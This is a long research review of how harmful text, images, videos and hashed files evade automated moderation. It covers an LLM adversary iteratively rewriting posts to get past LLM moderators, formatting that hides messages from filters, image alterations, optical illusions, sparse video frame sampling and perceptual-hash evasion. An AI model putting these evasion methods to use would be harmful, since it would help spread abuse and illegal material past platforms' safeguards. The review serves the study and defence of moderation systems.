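Smaller websites often buy moderation from a technology company instead of building their own. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five such services in 2024 with more than five million queries. Two of their four datasets, SBIC and ToxiGen, also appear in the AutoMod study. The other two are Civil Comments, which contains longer comments with mostly explicit abuse, and HateXplain, which contains short, explicit posts.

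The first figure in each cell is the share of harmless items the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful items it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
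| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 54% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

The 54% for OpenAI on ToxiGen is a correction. The paper prints 33.2%, but the accuracy and F1 score it reports for the same test both imply about 54%.

All five services missed far more harmful text on ToxiGen, where the hate is mostly indirect, than on Civil Comments. On HateXplain the main problem was false alarms, with every service flagging at least 41% of the harmless posts. No service was best on every benchmark, so a website that chose one based on a single benchmark could easily get worse results than it expected.

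Some of the errors come from the choice of threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful items, yet it scored a randomly chosen hateful item above a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time. The scores therefore contained useful information that was lost when the threshold was applied. For Google on HateXplain, the figure was 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, so no threshold could have separated hateful items from harmless ones well.

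The researchers also examined how individual words affected the scores, by swapping the names of groups in neutral sentences and by estimating each word's contribution. Services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, of which 200 were hateful and 200 harmless. At least 185 of the flagged statements were therefore harmless.

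In most of these tests, half of the items were hateful. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that only 0.29% of tweets are. At that rate, only about 3% of flags would be correct even with Amazon's error rates on Civil Comments, the lowest combined rates in the table.

### What readers see and what filters receive

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. People reading a page also see the size, colour and position of the words, which can make some stand out or appear to belong together. A filter may not receive these cues, or may receive them only as formatting codes that it has not learned to interpret.

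In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) tested whether uploaders could exploit this difference. They placed short harmful sentences inside harmless reviews and used visual formatting to draw the reader's eye to them. They then measured whether 370 participants noticed the harmful message.

In the first round, 120 people compared pairs of texts and chose the one in which the harmful message was easier to recognise. This reduced 108 kinds of formatting to 21. In the second round, 250 people looked at texts one at a time and typed out any harmful words they found. Some people who claimed to have recognised the whole message had copied words from the harmless review, while others who claimed to have seen only part of it reproduced it perfectly. The researchers therefore corrected the results by hand. They kept ten kinds of formatting that at least 80% of people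 could read, including one that 92% could read, the highest share.

People who expect harmful text may report it where there is none. To test for this, the researchers gave two further groups, 247 people in all, the same warnings but only harmless texts. These groups reported harmful content in about 3% of cases, so guessing can't explain recognition rates of 80% or more. Those rates come from participants who were looking for a hidden message. Someone scrolling past on a phone would probably notice fewer hidden messages, though a follower who knows what to look for might notice as many as the participants did.

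Before disguise, ten moderation systems detected between 45% and 100% of the harmful sentences, depending on the system and the type of harm. After each sentence was disguised once with the most readable formatting, they detected between 0% and 17%. Even in the least favourable case, about 77% of the disguised texts would both be recognised by readers and pass the filter, if the two outcomes were independent. With up to three attempts per sentence, the researchers report detection rates below 1%.

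On one commercial service, harmful sentences mixed into harmless text passed about 70% of the time without visual formatting and 99% of the time with it. Much of the effect therefore came from diluting the harmful words with innocent ones, as spammers did in the early 2000s. The formatting may have helped mainly by making the diluted message readable again. Sentences altered by older automatic methods, which change words or letters, passed only 5% to 63% of the time depending on the system, and those figures may include sentences that would have passed unaltered.

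Lowering the threshold helped little, because the systems then flagged more harmless text while still missing most of the disguised messages. A multimodal model that received a picture of the finished post would have the same information as the reader, but it might not interpret it correctly, and checking every post as a picture would require more computing.

### A test that adapts to the filter

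HateCheck and the datasets in the two 2025 audits are static, so every filter receives the same fixed set of items. This makes results easy to compare and repeat, but it leaves out the further attempts uploaders routinely make by editing a blocked post and trying again. Adaptive tests include these attempts, though their results depend on the skill of the person or program doing the rewriting.

*EvoHarmBench*, published by Jian and colleagues in August 2026, is a Chinese-language test of 5,002 posts in five categories of about 1,000 each: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that diverts users to other services. Professional moderators recorded what each post really meant, and software then grouped similar posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts.

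For each cluster, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rewrote every post using one shared strategy and submitted the rewrites to the moderator under test. It then examined the results and proposed a new strategy, which it kept only if the cluster's average score improved. This continued for twelve rounds. Because a strategy had to work across a whole cluster, the test measures whether a disguise is reusable, not just whether a single rewrite happens to get through.

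The moderators were thirteen language models given written moderation instructions. The table gives results for the seven leading models. "As found" is the share of the 5,002 posts that a model missed in their original form. "After adaptation" is the share whose final rewrite got past the model and kept a recognisable harmful meaning.

| Moderator | As found | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
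| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The other six moderators were much smaller models, three of them versions fine-tuned on moderation data, and they averaged 91.2% after adaptation.

The 80.3% success rate includes posts that the models would have missed anyway. The models originally caught 61.6% of posts and missed the other 38.4%. Even if every missed post also succeeded after rewriting, the remaining successes would make up 41.9% of all posts. Rewriting therefore got at least 68% of the originally caught posts past the leading models.

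Success rose quickly in the first few of the twelve rounds and then levelled off. Among the leading models, the average success rate after adaptation was 92% for pornography and 90% for gambling and fraud, but 62.5% for abuse. Jian and colleagues suggest that the most vulnerable categories offer more room for coded or flexible wording. An insult may be harder to rephrase without losing its force.

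The 38.4% figure does not show whether platforms should switch to the leading models, because every post in the collection had already escaped a platform's moderation. The models caught 61.6% of these posts, whereas the platforms' own filters would necessarily score zero. The collection also contains none of the posts that the platforms' filters caught and the models would have missed.

### What the adaptive result depends on

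Rewrites made to get past one model often get past others too, so keeping its filter secret would not fully protect a platform. Jian and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 1,000 final rewrites made against each model and submitted them unchanged to the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded, which is 66% to 73% of the success rate against the original model.

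That comparison overstates the transfer, because about a third of the posts would have passed without any rewriting. Against GPT-5.5, for example, the original posts passed 31.7% of the time. Rewrites made for Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised that to 48.7%, a gain of 17 percentage points, and rewrites made for GPT-5.5 itself raised it to 73.1%, a gain of 41 points. Across all six pairings, rewrites made for a different model achieved roughly 40% to 50% of the gain from rewrites made for the target model. The sampled posts may differ slightly from the full collection, but a disguise developed on one model does help against another, and being able to probe the actual filter helps considerably more.

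The choice of rewriting model mattered even more. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, the success rate after twelve rounds was 73.0% when DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did the rewriting, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did poorly mainly because it refused, wrote something harmless or returned a warning for 79% of requests.

For comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 37.1% of the posts in their original form. Rewriting them with Qwen3-32B would have raised an uploader's success rate by less than three percentage points, and using GPT-5.5 would have lowered it considerably. The experiment doesn't isolate writing ability, because the same model also judged whether each rewrite was still recognisable. A stricter judge would lower the success rate even if the rewrites were just as good. The 80.3% figure describes how the leading moderators fared against one particular opponent. Skilled human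 uploaders might do better or worse, but the test included no human rewriters for comparison.

The judge's reliability also affects the main result. People judged whether the harmful meaning was still recognisable in a sample of 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator. The automatic score agreed with them in only 60.7% of cases, while answering "yes" every time would have agreed in 81.3%. Most of the disagreements were over rewrites that people understood but the score rejected, so Jian and colleagues call their success rates a conservative lower bound.

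The 80.3% figure is probably too high, because people failed to recognise the harmful meaning in 16% of the rewrites that the score accepted. Removing the same proportion from the figure leaves about 67%. But people understood 77% of the rewrites that the score rejected, and adding those back could raise the figure to at most about 82%. The true rate depends on how many of those had passed the filter. Across that range, adaptation still makes the leading models miss far more than they did at first.

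*EvoHarmBench* contains no harmless posts, so it can't measure false positives, and a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect result. Under its advertising instructions, the moderator should let a post through when the evidence is insufficient. This is sensible for a platform that wants to avoid punishing ordinary users, but it increases the number of misses. Jian and colleagues point out that lenient instructions can't explain the difference between 38.4% and 80.3%, because they used the same instructions for both. Stricter instructions could still lower both numbers, but they would also block more harmless posts, which the test can't detect.

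The rewriting software also had advantages that an uploader usually lacks. It received the moderator's written reason for each decision, whereas a platform may tell the user only that it has removed the post. It could submit a cluster of 25 posts over repeated rounds, up to 300 submissions, without losing an account. The researchers on Twitch had to use real accounts and kept losing them. An uploader with fewer attempts and less feedback would presumably improve more slowly, though the rapid gains in the early rounds suggest that even a few attempts help.

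The evasion rates could also be quite different in other languages, because the posts reflect the habits of users on particular Chinese platforms. Jian and colleagues expect the underlying problem to exist elsewhere, and Yang and colleagues' results on English text are consistent with that.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since the ones in this test. By 2018, Perspective did much better on the 2017 disguises but still failed on a new one, so the newer models may likewise catch the old rewrites and miss new ones. A fair test would have to develop new rewrites against each of the newer models.

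## Controlled tests of image and video moderation

People can recognise a familiar object even when a picture is quite damaged, so uploaders can alter images more drastically than sentences. Most research on fooling image models, however, concerned changes too small to see. At NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2023, Stimberg and colleagues presented a benchmark of pictures that are obviously altered but still recognisable to people.

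### Visible alterations of harmless pictures

The researchers, all from Google, built 22 alterations similar to ones they had seen people use against the company's image filters. They include colour changes, geometric distortions, overlays, placing the picture inside another one, and changes made by machine-learning models. The test pictures came from ImageNet, a standard research collection of images of animals and everyday objects, so nobody had to handle forbidden material. A model that can't recognise a dog after a heavy alteration will presumably also struggle with a forbidden object altered the same way.

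ImageNet has 1,000 narrow classes, including more than 100 breeds of dog. People can't reliably tell breeds apart in a heavily altered picture, so the benchmark merges 207 of the classes into 16 broad groups, such as dogs, boats and clocks. The researchers tuned each alteration to confuse one strong model, then looked at 50 examples. If more than two were unrecognisable, they tried less damaging versions.

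Developers may train their models on 19 of the alterations but not on the other three, which test how models cope with unfamiliar disguises. A model gets credit for a picture only if it recognises all three held-out versions. This worst-case score simulates an uploader who tries three disguises and needs only one to work. A model that recognised 85% of pictures under each alteration, with independent errors, would have a worst-case score of only 0.85³, or about 61%.

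Stimberg and colleagues tested 38 existing models that had not been trained on the alterations, and the best scored about 62%. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family. Using a larger dataset for pretraining, the broad training a model gets before it learns its final task, helped less consistently. It improved one family's scores on all 22 alterations and another's on only some, and it made little difference when the researchers trained a model of the best-scoring type themselves.

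The content of the pretraining data may matter as well as the amount. Models pretrained on captioned pictures did unusually well on the held-out alteration that looked most like an ordinary photograph, perhaps because their pretraining data included similar pictures. Models that did well on unaltered pictures also tended to do well on altered ones, so some of the benefit of size may come from better recognition in general.

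Different models failed on different pictures. Counting a picture as correct if either of two leading models got it right would raise the score to 80%, and counting all 38 models would raise it to 95%. The researchers take this as evidence that a single model could realistically score above 80%. A platform can't combine the models this way because it doesn't know which one is right. It could block every picture that at least one model flags, but it would then also block every harmless picture that any of them flags by mistake.

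A score of 62% does not mean that 38% of disguised uploads would pass a filter, because some errors wouldn't matter to a filter, such as mistaking a car for a van when both are forbidden. The errors also include pictures that the model would have misclassified without any alteration, and a few that people couldn't recognise either. The tuning rule allowed 4% of pictures to be unrecognisable under each alteration, so up to 12% could be unrecognisable in at least one of the three versions.

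Like HateCheck, the benchmark is static, so it doesn't cover uploaders who adapt to the filter. Training on the 19 known alterations gave only limited protection against the three unfamiliar ones.

### Commercial services and images they had already flagged

In a July 2026 paper, Alecci and colleagues describe testing three commercial image-moderation services on forbidden material. They sent about 600,000 queries, using seven simple alterations, of which three are fixed and four have adjustable strength.

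The main comparison used 1,000 pornographic images. The services flagged 912, 962 and 985 of them before they were altered. Each service's results cover only the images it had flagged.

The fixed alterations changed between 0.8% and 44% of verdicts from unsafe to safe. The figure was below 9% in eight of the nine combinations of service and alteration and 44% in the other, so a service can do well against most simple changes and still have one serious weakness.

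The adjustable alterations are harder to judge because, at high enough strength, they make any picture unrecognisable, and a filter is right to pass an unrecognisable picture. With no limit on strength, 86% to 100% of the images that one service had flagged eventually passed. The researchers therefore used a similarity score that compares the structure of two images at several scales and equals 1 when they are identical. For each image, they took the most heavily altered version that scored above a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 0.6, one adjustable alteration changed 30% to 46% of verdicts, depending on the service.

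An altered image's similarity to the original is only a rough guide to whether people can still recognise what it shows. A photographic negative differs from the original at every point, yet people can usually tell what it shows, while a small smudge can hide the one detail that matters. Alecci and colleagues describe their altered images as recognisable but report no test with viewers. Their percentages therefore measure how often the filters' verdicts changed, and the rate of successful evasion could be lower if people could not recognise what some of the images that passed showed.

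Like *EvoHarmBench*, the test can't measure false alarms, so its results don't show whether the same alterations would also lead the services to flag harmless pictures.

The researchers tested one of the services on two more collections. The fixed alterations, which had changed 1% to 8% of its verdicts on the pornographic images, changed 16% to 35% on a collection of sexual, violent and self-harm images and 14% to 21% on a collection of hateful memes. In the mixed collection, verdicts on self-harm images were the easiest to change, and those on violent images were generally the hardest.

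The difference may be because the pornographic images were more clear-cut. The service flagged 91% of them, but only 23% of the mixed collection and 12% of the memes. Many of the images it flagged in those two collections may have scored just above the threshold, where a slight change is enough to bring them below it.

The meme result is also weak evidence of how well the service detects hate. Its documentation lists hate as a category for text only, so the service presumably flagged those memes for something else, such as violence or sexual content.

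### Failing to read and failing to understand

Conti and colleagues sorted Instagram posts by whether a filter might fail to extract the words or fail to interpret them. *Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces SmuggleBench, a test of both failures in multimodal models. It contains 1,700 images with harmful text. In 1,400, the text is hard for a model to read. In the other 300, the text is easier to read but its purpose is disguised, for example by making it resemble a harmless everyday document.

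The researchers identified nine kinds of disguise by grouping about a million images from the web. They collected 1,100 of the test images online and produced the other 600 with software. Three annotators examined each image, and an image stayed in the test only if at least two could read its message clearly.

Each model had to copy out any text in the image and then decide whether the image was safe. The text-extraction rate is the share of images for which the model's response contains every character of the harmful text. A low rate suggests that the model couldn't read the text, while a high rate combined with a high evasion rate suggests that it read the text but didn't understand it. The table gives the range across six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL.

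| Images | Evasion rate | Text-extraction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text that is hard for a model to read | 85% to 99% | 10% to 23% |
| Easier text with a hidden purpose | 83% to 99% | 45% to 64% |
| Average of all nine kinds of disguise | 84.5% to 98.6% | 22% to 37% |

In the first group, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84.9% of images but extracted the text from only 22.6%, so it must have passed at least 62.3% of the images without extracting their text. For GPT-5, the minimum is 88.6%.

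In the second group, Gemini called 83.7% of the images safe and extracted the text from 64.2%. These shares add up to 147.9%, so for at least 47.9% of the images, Gemini must have extracted the harmful text and still called the image safe. Across all six models, this minimum was between 42% and 50%.

The split is approximate because the extraction measure ignores the order of characters. A long response can contain all the right letters by accident, so a failure to read the message could be counted as a failure to understand it. The opposite error is also possible, because a model that misreads one character of a long phrase gets no credit even if it understood the message.

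Unlike Alecci and colleagues, Li and colleagues did not restrict their results to images that a model would have flagged without the disguise. Their main results also lack a comparison with the same words in plain type. Some of the evasion rate may therefore reflect lenient models rather than the disguise. The largest Qwen model wrongly flagged only 1.5% of 1,700 harmless images, so there may have been room to make it stricter.

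Model size made almost no difference here. The smallest Qwen model passed 91.9% of the images and the largest, with roughly 30 times as many parameters, passed 90.4%. Larger models did better in Google's benchmark, but those models only classify pictures. A multimodal model also has a large language component, and enlarging it may not improve the vision encoder, which processes the image. Li and colleagues blame the encoders for much of the failure, although they did not test different ones extensively.

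The test covers only still images, with mainly Chinese and English text. Developers have since replaced all six models with newer generations, so the evasion rates describe the models of 2025 better than those of late 2026.

### Hateful optical illusions

Image generators can produce a picture of a forest or a busy street in which the pattern of light and dark also forms a word or symbol. Some people have used this technique to spread hateful messages online. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filters detect these images.

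The researchers generated 1,860 pictures from 62 hateful words and symbols. Three of them checked the pictures and found a complete message in 1,571. They could see 1,031 of these messages immediately, while the other 540 became clear only after someone blurred or shrank the picture. The three checkers knew which messages might appear, so casual viewers would probably notice fewer.

Six moderation classifiers caught at most 21% of the hidden words and 25% of the hidden symbols. Nine multimodal models caught at most 10% of the words and 9% of the symbols. Disguise explains only part of these low rates, because the four commercial classifiers in the test also missed most of the same messages when they appeared openly, catching between 0% and 22% of the words and between 3% and 44% of the symbols.

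The comparison is much cleaner for GPT-4o, which flagged all 62 messages when they appeared openly but only 2.3% of the pictures with hidden words and 3.2% of those with hidden symbols. Even when the annotators could see the message immediately, it flagged only about 5% of the pictures with words and 4% of those with symbols.

Qu and colleagues then asked the multimodal models to identify the hidden content instead of judging it. The test included 260 illusions that contained only a digit, and no model identified more than 9.5% of those digits. The models mostly failed to detect the hidden shape, since a lenient policy or ignorance of hate symbols can't explain missing a harmless digit.

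The researchers traced the problem to CLIP's vision encoder, which many other models also use. CLIP represented the illusions mainly by their scenery, so it gave similar representations to pictures made from the same scene description, whatever message they contained. It learned from captioned pictures, and captions usually describe the most obvious content. The image data still contains the message, however, and blurring the fine detail before screening helped several models find it.

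### Videos checked a few frames at a time

A two-minute video at 30 frames per second contains 3,600 frames. Checking all of them would take a great deal of computing power, so many systems check only a small sample. *UNIVID* (2026) reports that its video-moderation model may miss a violation that appears in only one frame if that frame is not sampled.

The risk is easy to estimate. Suppose that a filter takes *n* evenly spaced frames, including the first and last, from a video of length *L*. The gap between them is *g* = *L*/(*n* − 1). If a scene lasts for a shorter time *d* and starts at a random moment, then

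P(no sampled frame shows the scene) ≈ 1 − *d*/*g*.

Suppose a member of the baking forum posts a two-minute recipe video that includes a four-second shot of the winner. If the filter samples 16 frames, they are eight seconds apart, so it has about an even chance of missing the shot. In a 20-minute video, the frames are 80 seconds apart and the chance of a miss rises to 95%. Viewers would easily see the shot in either video. The filter would have to sample more frames from longer videos to keep the risk constant.

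*Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models that answer questions about videos. The researchers inserted short violent, criminal or pornographic clips into 200 ordinary videos and asked the models, for example, whether the video contained violence. Depending on the model, the answer was "no" for an average of 93% to 100% of the altered videos.

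Frame sampling would account for only about half of these failures in a two-minute video, so the models must often have received a harmful frame and missed the harmful material in it. A second set of tests supports this. The researchers put harmful material into part of every frame or blended it with the whole picture, so every frame the models received contained it. The models still missed it in 71% to 100% of the videos on average.

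Cao and colleagues suggest two further causes. The models compress each frame to save computing power, which can remove small details, and their language components seem to give too little weight to what the vision encoder detects. In one model, the encoder alone recognised harmful videos considerably more often than the complete system.

The main results don't include how often each model recognised the harmful clips on their own, which makes the omission rates hard to interpret. A model that always answered "no" would have an omission rate of 100%, whatever the alteration. The five models are also small and old by current standards, and none is proprietary. Any system that samples frames this sparsely can miss content that falls between them, but these percentages apply only to the models tested.

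### Harm that no single frame contains

Checking more frames doesn't help when each frame is harmless by itself. On the baking forum, a close-up of one contestant followed by a shot of a trophy could reveal the winner.

*The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) examined filters for AI-generated video, using scenes of accidents, hazards and self-harm. The researchers rebuilt a typical filter from open-source parts and did not test any live service. Some clips passed even when the filter checked 97 frames. To test whether the harm lay in the motion, the researchers showed people clips with their frames in random order. People called only 11% of the shuffled clips harmful. When the frames were in order, a majority of viewers would have blocked 87% of the clips that the study's automated judge considered harmful.

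Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a larger scale in *Distributed Implicit Harm*. They generated 9,725 short videos with AI and checked them by hand. In the harmful videos, the message emerges only from a sequence of harmless scenes or from the combination of picture and sound. The rest use similar themes without a harmful message.

Twenty participants judged a sample of 144 videos, including some real ones from social media. Those who watched whole videos called 94% to 98% of the harmful ones harmful. Another group saw only the individual parts, in random order, and called 2.5% to 6% harmful. So the parts were innocuous on their own, and viewers needed no special knowledge to recognize the harm in the whole video.

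The researchers tested more than 30 multimodal models, and none detected as many as 45% of the harmful videos. The table shows results for three leading proprietary models on videos whose harmful content is spread across several scenes. In the second condition, the models also received a list of harm categories.

| Model | Harmful videos detected, no list | Harmful videos detected, with list | Harmless videos passed, no list / with list |
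|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.9% | 44.3% | 97.1% / 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.2% | 14.5% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 38.3% | 99.8% / 99.1% |

With the list, Gemini detected more than twice as many harmful videos and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones. A lower threshold for flagging videos would have increased both detections and false alarms, so the list must have helped the model distinguish harmful videos from harmless ones. Some of the earlier failures therefore occurred because Gemini lacked the information in the list. Even with the list, it missed more than half of the harmful videos.

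The models also flagged very few harmless videos, so a platform might catch more harmful ones by accepting more false alarms. But the participants who watched whole videos caught far more of the harmful videos while wrongly flagging only 3% to 6% of the harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in a set of 178 harmful videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, so it is not limited to generated footage. They chose the videos because they fitted the definition, so the set can't show how common such material is. Some of the people who made them may not have intended to evade a filter, since implying an insult through a comparison is also an ordinary way to make a nasty joke.

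### What newer models still fail to see

Most of the models in these tests have been replaced by much stronger ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models in November, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. The exam has 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of which include a picture. Many of the questions require skills that a filter needs, such as reading distorted words or recognising partly covered objects, although the exam doesn't test moderation itself.

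The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. The exam's stricter score groups questions into sets of four close variants and requires a model to answer each variant correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score.

The stricter score is more relevant to a filter when uploaders can post several versions of a picture, since one mistake may be enough to let the picture through. Small differences between versions did affect the models' answers. When one of the top 12 models made any mistake in a group, it usually still answered three of the four variants correctly every time.

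A language model classified 73% of all wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and a second model classified 72% that way. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. In 16% of the failed cases, the mistake concerned something partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over, which also happens when an uploader covers part of an image.

On vision questions, the strict score was 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 4.1% for the weakest model, a small one designed for speed. The low scores matter because platforms often use small, fast models for the first check.

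More reasoning effort helped little with vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. A model can check its arithmetic by working through it again, but if the encoder has lost part of a picture, more reasoning may not recover it.

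People and models also found different questions difficult. People were most accurate on vision questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematical ones (76%), while models did better on mathematics (98%) than on vision (83%). The percentages aren't directly comparable between the two groups because they answered somewhat different sets of questions. Reading text in images and counting objects were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. An uploader can exploit this difference to make a picture that people understand but software misreads.

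Other recent tests also found weaknesses in perception. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which includes GPT-6 Astra, the best score for recognising text content was 45.3%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) analysed 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to mistakes about what a picture implies, and 5% to faulty abstract reasoning. These proportions depend on the questions and on how the researchers defined each category, but neither result suggests that better logic alone would fix these weaknesses.

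*HumanVQA* (2026) reports more favourable results. Of the 518 questions that at least 85% of participants answered correctly, 261 were also answered correctly by all eleven strong models in the comparison, and only two were answered incorrectly by nine or more of them. All eleven models also correctly answered 18 questions that at most half of the participants got right. On this evidence, very few pictures are easy for people and hard for nearly all good models.

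The difference probably comes largely from how the researchers chose their questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models got wrong, so their exam overstates how often models misread everyday pictures. Uploaders also select for failure, since they reuse whatever gets past the filter. The exam may therefore be a better guide to how models handle disguised pictures than ordinary ones, even though nobody designed its questions to evade a filter.

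A platform would gain more from using several models if their mistakes overlapped less. In *Humanity's First Exam*, when at least three models failed within a group of four variants, the hardest variant accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random variant. A second model would therefore help, but less than if the two models' mistakes were unrelated.

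## Tests of matching against known harmful files

Hash matching avoids much of the difficulty of image classification because the software only has to decide whether an upload shows the same picture as a file on a list.

A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like, whereas a cryptographic hash finds only exact copies. Meta's PDQ hash reduces a picture to 64 by 64 grey pixels and measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark. Patterns with values above the median become 1s, and the rest become 0s. Resizing hardly affects these patterns, so most of the 256 bits stay the same.

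### Counting the bits that differ

Software usually compares two perceptual hashes by counting the bit positions where they differ, a number called the Hamming distance. It reports a match if the distance is no greater than a chosen threshold.

Suppose the baking forum has listed the leaked photograph of the winner and uses hashes of only 16 bits. These bit strings are made up.

| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ from the listed photograph |
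|---|---|---|
| Listed photograph | 1011 0010 1100 0111 | 0 |
| Resized copy | 1011 0110 1100 0101 | 2 |
| Different contestant at the same table | 0011 1010 1100 0001 | 4 |
| Screenshot of the photograph with a menu bar | 1001 0110 1000 1101 | 5 |
| Lighthouse at night | 0001 1011 0110 0100 | 8 |

No threshold classifies every picture correctly. With a threshold of 2, the forum catches the resized copy but misses the screenshot, and with a threshold of 5, it catches both but also blocks the innocent picture of another contestant.

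False matches like this occur with real hashes. *MONET* (2026) used a 64-bit hash called pHash to remove duplicates from a large collection of images for training image generators. It found unrelated pictures whose hashes differed by a single bit, including a bee, a bird and a coffee mug, each small and on a plain background.

The risk also grows with the length of the list. If *f* is the chance that an unrelated picture matches any one entry, and the list has *N* entries, then

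P(at least one false match) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*,

assuming that the comparisons are independent. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, write that a service with millions of entries needs an *f* of one in ten million or lower. For moderation it would have to be much lower. With a million entries, that rate would still produce a false match for about 9.5% of innocent pictures.

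The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children's list had 47.2 million entries, according to a 2020 figure. To flag only one innocent picture in 10,000 against that list, *f*, the rate of false matches per comparison, would have to be about one in 470 billion. Stricter matching also misses more copies. When Kazempourradi and colleagues held the rate at one in ten million, the best of the image fingerprints they tested found 75.5% of altered copies.

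### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

Much of the argument about robustness concerns three hashes.

| Hash | Origin | Length | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Microsoft, 2009 | 1,152 bits | More than 70 companies, including Cloudflare and Dropbox |
| PDQ | Meta, 2019 | 256 bits | Matching by platforms and hash-sharing programmes |
| NeuralHash | Apple, 2021 | 96 bits | Proposed for checking photographs on users' own devices |

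PhotoDNA and PDQ use fixed formulas that engineers designed. NeuralHash is a learned hash, produced by a neural network trained on many images.

### Two studies with opposite conclusions

In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) tested PDQ and four simpler hashes. In a black-box test, they altered 1,000 listed images in each of ten runs, and more than 99.9% stopped matching while keeping their content. The attack failed on only one image, with one of the simpler hashes. They concluded that current perceptual hashes do not withstand such attacks and that there is no straightforward fix.

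Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) argued in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* that earlier studies had given the evader too much freedom. When they limited how visibly an image could change and how many times the evader could query the hash, they found that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash were notably robust.

PDQ is the only hash that appears in both studies, so it gives the most direct comparison.

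| | Jain and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 in each of ten runs | 100 |
| Queries allowed per image | Up to 8 million | About 5,000 |
| Limit on change per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1 | No fixed limit | 0.1 |
| Bits that had to differ, out of 256 | More than 70, 85 or 90 | At least 77 |
| Evasion rate | 100% | At most 1% |

Most of the gap must come from the number of queries or from differences in how the two teams searched. The required distances are similar, and the limit on visible change explains only part of the gap, because 73.4% of the altered images in the first study stayed within 0.1 even at the hardest threshold. Most images in the first study needed only a few per cent of the 8 million queries, but that is still far more than 5,000.

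Whether 5,000 queries is a realistic limit depends on where the hash runs. In both studies, the evader saw the hash itself after each query. Someone uploading to an ordinary platform learns at most whether the file got through, and may lose the account or be reported to the police after a match. Even 5,000 queries is more than that person could realistically make. Jain and colleagues studied client-side scanning, in which an encrypted messaging app checks pictures on the user's phone before sending them. A company can't easily limit how often people run software on their own devices. Both studies could therefore be right about PDQ, each for a different kind of system.

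### How much of a hash has to change

The second study's results are less reassuring than its conclusion. Madden and colleagues tried six search methods, and at their chosen distance of 30% of the bits, the evasion rate for PhotoDNA ranged from 0% to 92% depending on the method. The highest rate is the relevant one because an uploader who fails with one method can try another. In an appendix, they say only that "some" of the hashes, such as PDQ and NeuralHash, could be considered robust to evasion.

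The results also depend heavily on the 30% requirement. The table shows the highest evasion rate any of the six methods achieved on the 100 images.

| Share of bits that had to change | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 100% | 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 92% | 1% | 28% |

They chose 30% because the hashes of most unrelated pictures differ by more than that. But an uploader only has to change a picture's hash by more than the platform's threshold, not make it look unrelated, and a long list of known harmful files pushes platforms towards a low threshold.

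Jain and colleagues based their false-match estimates on a list of 100,000 images and 4.5 billion pictures sent per day, WhatsApp's reported volume in 2017.

| PDQ threshold, out of 256 bits | Innocent pictures flagged per day | Share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | About 1 million | 0.02% |
| 85 | About 130 million | 2.9% |
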